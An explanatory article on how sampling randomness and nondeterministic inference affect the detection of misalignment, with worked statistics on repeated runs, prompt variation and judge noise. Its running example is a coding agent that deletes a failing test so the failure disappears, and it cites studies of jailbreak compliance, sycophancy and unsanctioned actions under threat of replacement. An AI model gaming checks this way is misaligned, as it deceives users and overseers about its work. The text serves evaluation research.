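# Does run-to-run variation in AI model outputs help or hinder the detection of misalignment?

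## Why does the same prompt give different answers, and what is an evaluator looking for?

Run-to-run variation is the tendency of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce different outputs from the same prompt. Most of the differences are small, such as in word choice or the order of points, but some matter a good deal. Given identical instructions, a model that writes software may fix a bug on one occasion and delete the test that exposed it on another. Companies, government institutes and academic groups test models for this kind of misbehaviour, and much of that testing consists of sending a model a prompt and examining the output. The basic unit of evidence is the run, which is one complete output or sequence of actions that a model produces from a given starting point. The value of a single run as evidence depends on how much the next one could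 differ from it.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, places the deliberate randomness in the decoder. Computing the probabilities involves no chance, at least under controlled conditions.

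Suppose a coding agent (a model that can run commands and edit files as well as write) has got as far as "The test still fails, so I will", and suppose only three tokens can follow: "fix" with a score of 2, "ask" with a score of 1 and "delete" with a score of −1. The probability of token $i$ with score $z_i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how far sampling departs from the most likely token. The scores stay the same at every temperature, but the probabilities do not:

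| Temperature | "fix" | "ask" | "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

To sample a token, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, "fix" covers 0 to 0.705, "ask" covers the next range up to 0.965, and "delete" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.42 gives "fix" and a draw of 0.98 gives "delete". The draws come from a deterministic algorithm that imitates chance, starting from a number called the sampling seed. The same seed gives the same draws, and so the same text, if everything else is identical. Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most likely token. Users usually request it by setting the temperature to 0, which software has to treat as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

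A model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of outputs it could give, with the probability of each. This distribution is too large to write out. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of only twenty tokens. An evaluator therefore has to sample outputs and infer the rest of the distribution from them.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle it

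On most real servers, greedy decoding doesn't give the same answer every time, although in theory it should. Computers round numbers to a limited precision as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from an AI company, gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ returns 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1. A server that handles many users processes their requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes how the software splits up its sums. The last digits of a token's score therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. This usually makes no difference, but it can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

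The company measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but generating them took longer.

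Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. They also recorded a near-tie between two words at the same place in the same text. In one run the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

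Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and rejects it, because one matrix multiplication repeated 1,000 times on the same chip gave results identical to the last bit. It attributes the variation to the changing load on the server instead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts the server-load explanation and describes a deterministic mode built on it. Yuan and colleagues' data also seem compatible with it, since batch size was one of the things they varied. Under either explanation, an evaluator who rents access to a model over the internet can't count on getting a repeatable answer by requesting temperature 0. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes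 this as normal in November 2026.

### From one token to a different outcome

A changed token matters because the text often doesn't return to its old course afterwards. The model computes every later token from all the text so far, including the token that changed. In an agent, the effect also passes through the outside world. A different word leads to a different command, the command returns a different result, and the next step starts from that result.

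In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They traced in detail two runs of the same model at temperature 0, on a task to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. The outputs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file at an assumed location, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

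Early splits like this one are common, though models differ. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps of a run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a Llama model's runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks, against 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. But the point where two runs first differ need not be where the outcome is settled, and later draws can matter too. *Divergent Paths* (2026) studied agents that investigate a case and then give a diagnosis. When the researchers kept the investigation fixed and drew the diagnosis again, between 17% and 34% of the investigations, depending on the model, led to right diagnoses on some draws and wrong ones on others. Some of the variation in agents also comes from outside the model, since a web page or a database can change between two runs even when the seed is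 fixed.

### Other prompts and other copies

Variation between runs on one prompt is easy to confuse with variation between prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Re-running the original wording, however often, would not reveal this.

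Retrained copies of a model also vary. A training seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting values and the order of the examples, and is unrelated to the sampling seed of a single run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models: 25 mixtures of training data, three pretraining seeds for each, and two safety-training seeds for each of those. The study drew 20 responses from every model to each of about 3,200 adversarial prompts, recorded how often the model failed to refuse, and correlated these rates, prompt by prompt, between pairs of models. The correlation was 0.984 between copies that shared a pretraining run and differed only in their safety-training seed. It fell to 0.811 with a new pretraining seed, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data differed as well.

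A measurement like this mixes variation from sampling with variation from training. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so Chang and colleagues had to estimate and correct for sampling noise before they could isolate the effect of training. Reusing a training seed also does not guarantee the same model. When they repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the new model agreed with the original barely more than a model trained from a different seed would. All of their models have a billion parameters or fewer, and the exact correlations may not carry over to commercial systems. Retraining can also change how often a model misbehaves overall. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data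 with different training seeds, had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

An evaluator who runs one prompt a thousand times on one copy of a model learns a lot about how that copy responds to that prompt, but fairly little about how it would respond to a reworded prompt or how a retrained version would behave.

### What the evaluator is looking for

Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers and users intend, as distinct from a lack of ability. The agent that broke Django was incompetent, whereas an agent that deletes a failing test to make the failure disappear may be competent but has done something its user did not want. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such systematic tendencies "propensities" and treats them as something to measure separately from capabilities.

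Definitions of misalignment differ in how much they imply about the cause of a model's behaviour. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, applies "misaligned" to systems whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, refers to a propensity to act contrary to human values and intentions, but it labels the observed conduct "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" suggests that the model's values caused the conduct, and the observations often allow other explanations.

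An evaluator can't see a tendency directly. Philosophers have long had the same trouble with dispositions such as fragility, which a glass has even if nobody ever drops it. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is yes-or-no: a thing is disposed to break when struck if striking it would break it. This gives no usable answer for a model that samples its output, because the coding agent would delete the test on some runs and not on others, even though the model and the prompt stay the same.

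A later analysis by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suits the case better. On their view a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of the possible cases, so that one thing can be more disposed to break than another. For a language model, then, a disposition is how likely the model is to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation. The Encyclopedia records an objection, which is that nobody knows how to count or weigh the possible cases. With a single prompt the objection has little force, because the output distribution supplies the weights. Angell and colleagues define the quantity for one prompt $c$ as

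$$p(c) = \Pr_{x \sim \text{model}(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\,h(x; c) = 1\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is an output drawn from the model's distribution for $c$, and $h$ is the judge, the model or program that decides whether an output counts as a failure. The expression gives the failure probability, which is the chance that a single run on a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. The objection applies again to a whole kind of situation, because somebody has to choose which prompts belong to it and how much each should count. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has the same average failure probability as one that always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never fails on the rest, but the two models behave very differently.

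Järviniemi and colleagues treat the chance of an unsanctioned action as a function of twelve features of the situation, such as whether the model faces replacement. They fit this function to more than 600,000 runs of 23 models to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the odds of such an action. A rise in probability from 1% to 2% counts as about the same size as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

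Small probabilities matter because models are run so many times in ordinary use. Angell and colleagues point out that a model that fails once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average. The answer to "Does this model misbehave?" will very often be "yes, at some rate", so the useful questions are how often it misbehaves and in what situations.

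### Two opposed arguments

One argument holds that this randomness makes misalignment harder to detect. A safety test should support a claim that other people can check. If a second laboratory sends the same prompt to the same model and gets a different result, it can't easily tell whether the first laboratory made a mistake, the provider changed the model or the outputs differed by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues make this complaint about benchmark scores for coding agents, where an apparent gain of two or three percentage points may be noise, and the same reasoning applies to safety scores. It also applies to safety certificates, since a clean set of runs covers outputs that may never recur, while the model in use goes on to produce millions of others. The judge is often a language model too, which adds its own variation. And a failure that appears once and then vanishes is hard to study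 and hard to repair with confidence, since it might not have recurred even without the repair.

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a language model computes a distribution over outputs rather than a single answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that reducing this distribution to one canonical output per prompt hides what an evaluator most needs to know. According to the paper, deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare, dangerous answers, which appear only across many samples and varied prompts. Each run is a new sample of what the model might do in the same situation, so the share of bad runs estimates the probability of failure. The coding agent from the example above would pass a greedy test every time, because "fix" always has the highest score. At temperature 1 it writes "delete" about once in 28 runs, and an evaluator who ran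 the prompt 200 times would almost certainly see it.

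## How far can a single run mislead an evaluator?

Many safety benchmarks send each prompt to a model once and count the answers that pass. At temperature 1, the coding agent that writes "delete" about once in 28 runs would nearly always pass such a benchmark. That pass would reflect what the agent usually does, but an evaluator could wrongly conclude from it that the agent never deletes a test. Researchers have started to measure how often single runs mislead evaluators in this way on real safety prompts.

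### One run against twenty

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial help with warnings, and compliance.

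The paper's Safety Stability Index is the share of runs that land in the most common class. If $n_c$ of a request's $n$ runs fall in class $c$, then

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{n}$$

Larsen ran each request 20 times and sorted the responses into classes, such as refusal or partial answer. A single run picked at random matched the request's most common class in 92.4% of cases, so it gave an untypical label to about one request in 13. Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, changed class at least once over the 20 runs. Larsen's index measures the share of runs that fall in the most common class, so a request that draws 20 refusals scores 1. One request for copyrighted material drew 11 partial answers, 7 compliant ones and 2 refusals, and scored 0.55. Among the five seeds run at each temperature, the average index fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature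 1. The drop was small because most requests got the same treatment every time.

Several of the study's choices push these figures up. Most benchmarks use one temperature, and at a fixed temperature a single run agreed with the majority 94.2% to 97.7% of the time. Some of the changes were only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests that changed class fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also adds some noise, since the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when only responses on which two judges agreed were included. Instability also varies by topic. Copyright requests had a mean index of 0.568, against 0.990 for requests about self-harm, so much of the instability concerns a subject on which it isn't obvious what the model should do.

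Even on the lenient count, about one request in nine got full compliance on some runs and not on others. Larsen did not test large commercial models, whose responses may vary more or less between runs than those of the models tested.

### What three runs can catch

Larsen recommends at least three runs per request. Three runs agreed with the majority of all 20 in 95.0% of cases, and at a fixed temperature they agreed with the majority of the five seeds in 97% to 99%. This is reasonable advice for finding a model's usual answer, but much less useful for finding misalignment, because the study's "ground truth" is itself a majority vote. If a model complies with a request in 6 runs out of 20, it counts as refusing, and three refusals in a row count as a correct result, even though the six compliant runs are what someone looking for misalignment needs to find.

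Suppose each run on a prompt fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. Three runs include at least one failure with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. A majority of the three fail with probability $3p^2-2p^3$.

| Failure probability | At least one failure in 3 runs | Majority of 3 runs fail | At least one failure in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 97.2% |
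| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 65.1% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.03% | 9.6% |

Three runs will probably reveal a failure that happens half the time, but they will probably miss one that happens a tenth of the time, and they are close to useless at 1%. Majority voting makes rare failures even harder to detect. With a 10% failure probability, a single run exposes the problem one time in ten, but a majority vote over three runs does so less than one time in 35. Larsen also suggests voting for high-stakes decisions, but an evaluator who followed that suggestion when searching for rare misbehaviour would do more runs and be less likely to detect it.

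Even 20 runs can miss rare compliance, though less often than a single run. Across the four models, Larsen found at least one compliant answer in 454 of 3,504 pairs of model and request. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two, so in a typical pair the model complied about half the time. Many requests may also have had a compliance rate of only 1%, and 20 runs would have missed more than four-fifths of those.

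### Once in k runs, or every time

People who test agents on ordinary tasks have run into the same problem from the other side, since they want to know whether an agent that solved a task today will solve it tomorrow. They use two scores. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in $k$ runs. The second, pass^k, is the share it solves in all $k$. For a task with success probability $s$ per run, the expected values are

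$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = s^k$$

An evaluator who runs each task once can't distinguish between two very different agents that both score 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Over five runs, the first agent would solve 50% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and the same 50% every time (pass^5). The second would solve about 97% at least once and 3% every time.

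In safety testing, a run succeeds if the model behaves well, and a developer usually wants every run to succeed. So the score that matters for deployment is pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. The chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − pass^k.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how consistent agents are from run to run. The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks, such as looking things up on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, using temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as $(2\hat p-1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which it succeeded. The score is 1 when all five runs succeed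 or all five fail, 0.36 when one differs from the other four, and 0.04 when they split three to two.

Consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both benchmarks. With only five runs, the measure also slightly overstates consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the project's public leaderboard, reports a substantial gap for all the models between pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k runs succeed). Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to do a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes it harder to check their behavior against a fixed procedure.

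Most of this concerns competence, and Rabanser and colleagues explicitly leave value alignment out of their study. They point out that an agent could be perfectly consistent while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. An agent that deleted the failing test on all five runs would get the top consistency score. So although inconsistency makes an agent harder to assess, an evaluator can't treat consistency as a sign of good behaviour.

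### The error of an average

Published safety results are usually averages over many prompts, and an average varies less from run to run than any single answer in it. How much less depends on where the variation occurs.

Let $p_i$ be the failure probability on prompt $i$. An evaluator runs $N$ prompts $k$ times each and records $\bar x_i$, the share of runs on prompt $i$ that fail. For a given prompt, $\bar x_i$ scatters around $p_i$ with variance $p_i(1-p_i)/k$, which is the ordinary variance of a proportion. If the prompts are a random sample from some larger set of situations, then $p_i$ also varies from one prompt to the next. The law of total variance adds the two sources:

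$$\text{Var}(\bar x_i) = \sigma_B^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{k}, \qquad \sigma_B^2 = \text{Var}(p_i), \qquad \sigma_W^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between runs on one prompt. Averaging over $N$ independently chosen prompts divides the whole expression by $N$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Nk}$$

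The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the square root of this variance. Extra prompts shrink both terms, but extra runs shrink only the second. An evaluator who cares only about these $N$ prompts can drop the first term.

Take a model and 100 prompts. On 90 of them the model never fails, and on the other 10 it fails half the time, so its true failure rate is 5%. The variance between prompts is $0.1 \times 0.5^2 - 0.05^2 = 0.0225$, and the variance between runs is $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Scaling the test up in different ways gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

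| Test | Error for exactly these prompts | Error if the prompts are a sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 prompts, unlimited runs | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 prompts of the same mix, 1 run each | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Running each of these 100 prompts ten times instead of once cuts the error by two-thirds if the evaluator cares only about those prompts. But test prompts usually stand for a wider range of situations. In that case, ten runs per prompt cut the error by only about a quarter, and further runs could never bring it below 1.5 points. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would reduce the error far more.

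With one run per prompt, an evaluator who sees a 5% failure rate can't tell whether a tenth of the prompts fail half the time, a twentieth fail every time, or all of them fail 5% of the time. A developer would want to know which prompts are likely to fail again, since a prompt that always fails is far easier to study than a fault that occasionally affects every prompt. The evaluator needs at least two runs on the same prompt to begin to separate these cases.

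The error matters most in comparisons. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Suppose the old and new models are both identical to the one in the example, and each gets one run on each of the same 100 prompts. Their scores will still differ by three points or more about 26% of the time. With ten runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference falls from 2.2 points to 0.7, and a spurious three-point gap becomes very rare. Repeats help more here than in the table's last column because both models face the same prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts affects them equally.

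### Whether shallow tests flatter a model

In all these cases, noise can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. One run per prompt therefore gives a less precise rate than a hundred runs, but not a systematically lower one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict this.

Broadwater ran about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories on four models at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times each. In the three-run test, Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Over 100 runs per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides differences that matter in deployment.

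The number of runs can't explain a gap that large. The scoring scheme gives 1 point for a safe answer, half a point for one that fails to refuse clearly, and 0 for any other. Applying it to the 100-run results gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below the three-run scores. The prompts were the same, and with 270 runs per model, the standard error of the score is at most about 0.02. So something else probably differed between the two phases.

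Failure rates also depend heavily on how failure is defined. About 14% of Gemma's answers counted as failures only because they steered around a harmful request without explicitly refusing it. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. If only harmful content counts, the failure rate is 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS. Gemma fails about 2.5, 4.3 or 11.4 times as often as GPT-OSS, depending on which of the three definitions is used.

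One of Broadwater's findings does follow from the number of runs per prompt. For all four models, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower after 100 runs than after three. This is expected, since each further run gives a prompt another chance to produce a failure. A test with few runs per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of a model's average failure rate, but it tends to underestimate how many prompts can make the model fail. An evaluator who reports "no failures on 95% of prompts" should also state the number of runs per prompt.

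### New wordings and new copies

Repeating a prompt does not test how a model responds to different wording. When Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents five paraphrases of each task, models differed widely in how much their performance dropped, although most coped well with deliberately introduced technical faults. An agent that handles a failed database connection may still make mistakes when a user writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

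There is less evidence on how wording affects misalignment tests. In a small experiment in mid-2026, researchers reworded prompts from three tests in 26 ways meant to preserve the meaning, and ran them on 14 models. The tests covered dishonesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers also ran each original prompt 20 times to measure how much a model's score varies when the prompt stays the same. On the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores varied more between wordings than between repeats. Most models showed the same pattern on the other two tests, but less clearly.

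Rewording a prompt shifted models' behavior in mostly unpredictable directions. More capable models were not generally steadier, and bigger changes to the prompt did not have bigger effects. The one consistent pattern was that framing a question as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. The experiment used only seven original prompts, with only four runs of each new wording. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no outcome, four runs give a standard error of 25 percentage points, so much of the variation may be chance. Even these limited findings depended on the 20 repeats of the original prompts.

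The wording of a test scenario contributes to the between-prompt variance, so an evaluator can reduce its effect by writing each scenario in several ways. If the aim is to judge a training method, or a model that the developer will train further before release, the error also includes a third term, $\sigma_C^2$, for the variance between copies of the model. An evaluator who tests one copy has a sample of one, so this term isn't divided by $N$ or $k$ and is harder to reduce.

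The harmfulness scores of the five fine-tuned copies of a small Llama model spanned 0.09, which gives a rough idea of how much copies can vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that range across five copies corresponds to a standard deviation of just under 0.04, or about 4 points out of 100. This was the most extreme case in the study, and some of the spread is sampling noise, but it is several times the half-point error from ten runs per prompt in the worked example. Chang and colleagues also found that a new pretraining seed changes which prompts fail, so the prompts that one copy fails on are an imperfect guide to those the next copy will fail on.

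None of this matters to an evaluator who tests the exact copy that will go into use, unless the developer fine-tunes that copy afterwards and keeps the old test results.

### Averaging the noise away

Run-to-run variation can be treated as ordinary measurement error, which other sciences have long dealt with. An evaluator can estimate the variance between runs from repeats, estimate the variance between prompts from the spread of the prompt averages, and report the result with a standard error. Repeating simple prompts is also cheap. Broadwater puts the cost of testing one model on 225 prompts, including the judge, at about $0.06 with three runs each and $0.95 with fifty. Long agent tasks cost much more, so evaluators have to choose between running each task more times and adding more tasks.

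Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects its users, recommends averaging scores over several attempts per evaluation and publishing enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It also suggests at least 100 distinct test items for complex multi-turn conversations and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. With one run per item and a 5% failure rate, those sizes give standard errors of 2.2 and 0.7 percentage points, regardless of how much of the variance comes from prompts and how much from runs. A hundred items are therefore enough to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 15% one, but not from a 7% one. Averaging several attempts helps, but as in the worked example, it can't make up for having too few items.

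Averaging in this sense differs from taking a majority vote, which would pass a model that fails two runs out of ten and discard its 20% failure rate. The reply works only for evaluators who keep that rate.

Repeating runs helps only with errors that differ from run to run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the configuration of the test machines alone could shift coding benchmark scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models. Ten runs on a badly configured machine repeat the same error, and their close agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. The formula for the standard error assumes independent runs. Broadwater warns that runs sharing a server or a temporary fault may not be independent, which would make the calculated error too small. Repeating the test at a second laboratory with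 its own machines is a better check for this problem than adding runs at the first.

How much error an evaluator can accept depends on how rare the failures are. An error of half a percentage point is small enough for comparing two models that fail one time in twenty. But Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. For comparison, they cite an aviation standard of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A test with a few thousand runs could average away nearly all of its noise and still have almost no chance of distinguishing a model that meets such a standard from one that fails a thousand times as often.

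## Would switching the randomness off, or turning it up, help?

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove nearly all run-to-run variation, as Thinking Machines Lab did, instead of averaging over it. How much that helps depends on what they want to know.

### What repeatable runs are good for

The main benefit of switching the randomness off is exact replay. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test forty steps into a task, and does this in 2% of runs. A developer who can't replay the run will need 50 more attempts on average to see another deletion, and the new one may come about differently. With a deterministic setup, the developer can reproduce the original run and examine what the model was computing just before the deletion.

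Running deterministically also makes two versions of a model easier to compare, because any difference in their outputs must come from whatever the developer changed. But that difference may mean very little. When two tokens are nearly tied, as "know" and "have" were in Yuan and colleagues' example, a tiny change to the weights can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the text. The developer then knows that the two versions differ on this prompt, but not which one misbehaves more often.

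A deterministic setup runs somewhat slower. If it also uses greedy decoding, the evaluator sees only one answer per prompt, whereas a thousand users who send that prompt may see hundreds. Replaying a failure doesn't require greedy decoding, though. With a deterministic setup, the evaluator can run the prompt at temperature 1 with 200 different sampling seeds, record the seeds, and replay whichever runs failed.

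### What greedy decoding hides

Suppose the agent's behaviour depends on a single word, which is "fix" with probability 98% and "delete" with probability 2%. Like the agent in the earlier example, it would pass every greedy test, however many the evaluator ran.

Adding prompts to a greedy test doesn't help if the model has a low probability of failing on each one. On 500 prompts with a 2% failure probability each, a greedy test would record no failures, while one sampled run per prompt would record about ten. In this simple case, greedy decoding rounds every probability to 0 or 1, so an agent that deletes the test in 49% of sampled runs would never delete it under greedy decoding, while one that deletes it in 51% would always do so.

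Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse than it is, because the most likely token may not lead to the most likely behaviour. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 40% of the time, "I" 35% of the time and "Sorry" 25% of the time, and it complies after "Sure" but refuses after the other two. It refuses in 60% of sampled runs but complies in every greedy run, since those always start with "Sure". *Position* (2025), which argues that safety evaluations of language models lack robustness, lists "greedy decoding only" among their flaws.

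Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable on ordinary software. When Larsen ran each harmful request five times at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on the model, got responses in more than one class. At temperature 1, the range was 13% to 24%.

### Randomness in the judge

Turning the randomness off makes more sense for the judge than for the model being tested, because variation in the model's outputs is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, while variation in the judge's verdicts on the same output is only measurement error. Evaluators often set the judge's temperature to 0 for this reason, and *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) did so for most of its tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as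 70% at temperature 1.

Some test software never sets the judge's temperature. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Aisev called its judge without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on borderline items switched between pass and fail, with a nearly even split on the items that varied most.

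Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the switching but did not end it. Tamba made 690 calls, using models from two providers and five sampling configurations. Even when the judge could choose only the most likely token at each step, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still got different verdicts on different runs. This result doesn't show how common borderline items are in a whole test, but a few can matter when a developer uses a fixed pass mark. If 10 items out of 100 are coin flips for the judge, the pass rate will have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points between gradings of the same answers, so a model could clear a 95% threshold in one grading and miss it in the next.

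Averaging five grades for each answer would cut that standard deviation to 0.7 points, without any new runs of the model under test. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the correlation between the judge's mean scores and the true ranking stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. The responses came from the two ends and the middle of the scale, which made them fairly easy to rank, so a judge might do worse on responses that are closer together.

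A repeatable judge can still be wrong in the same way every time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a judge's preference was between the same two answers, and how often its preferences contradicted one another, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the two models tested across temperatures, both measures barely changed between 0.1 and 0.9. The choice of judge also affects the results. When Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge the same responses in place of a Llama model, the measured share of requests on which Llama 3.1 8B changed its behaviour fell from 32% to 27.3%.

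Tamba recommends that test software report how much the judge's grades vary for the same output, alongside the scores. An evaluator can measure this by having the judge grade one saved output several times. Any additional variation when the model writes new outputs comes from the model.

### When the provider fixes the temperature

Tamba also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer allow temperature control, so evaluators who use them as judges can't set it to 0. This is essentially correct. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a log of changes for developers, both models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything other than its default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add that the company removed the setting from its Python toolkit in August 2026, and that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can also reject it. Some older models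 still allow it, since an entry from November describes what happens when a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses a non-default value.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on hard reasoning tasks. The evidence here for OpenAI's models comes from users of the company's developer forum. In *GPT-5 models*, one user quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only a temperature of 1. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off.

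An outside tester of such a model can't use greedy decoding, raise the temperature or replay a run exactly. The tester can still send the same prompt many times at the default setting, which is the one customers get. The resulting failure rate applies directly to the model in use, whereas a greedy result would describe a system that no customer can run. These limits therefore do little to hinder estimates of failure probabilities, but they make individual failures harder to study, because the tester has only a saved transcript to work from.

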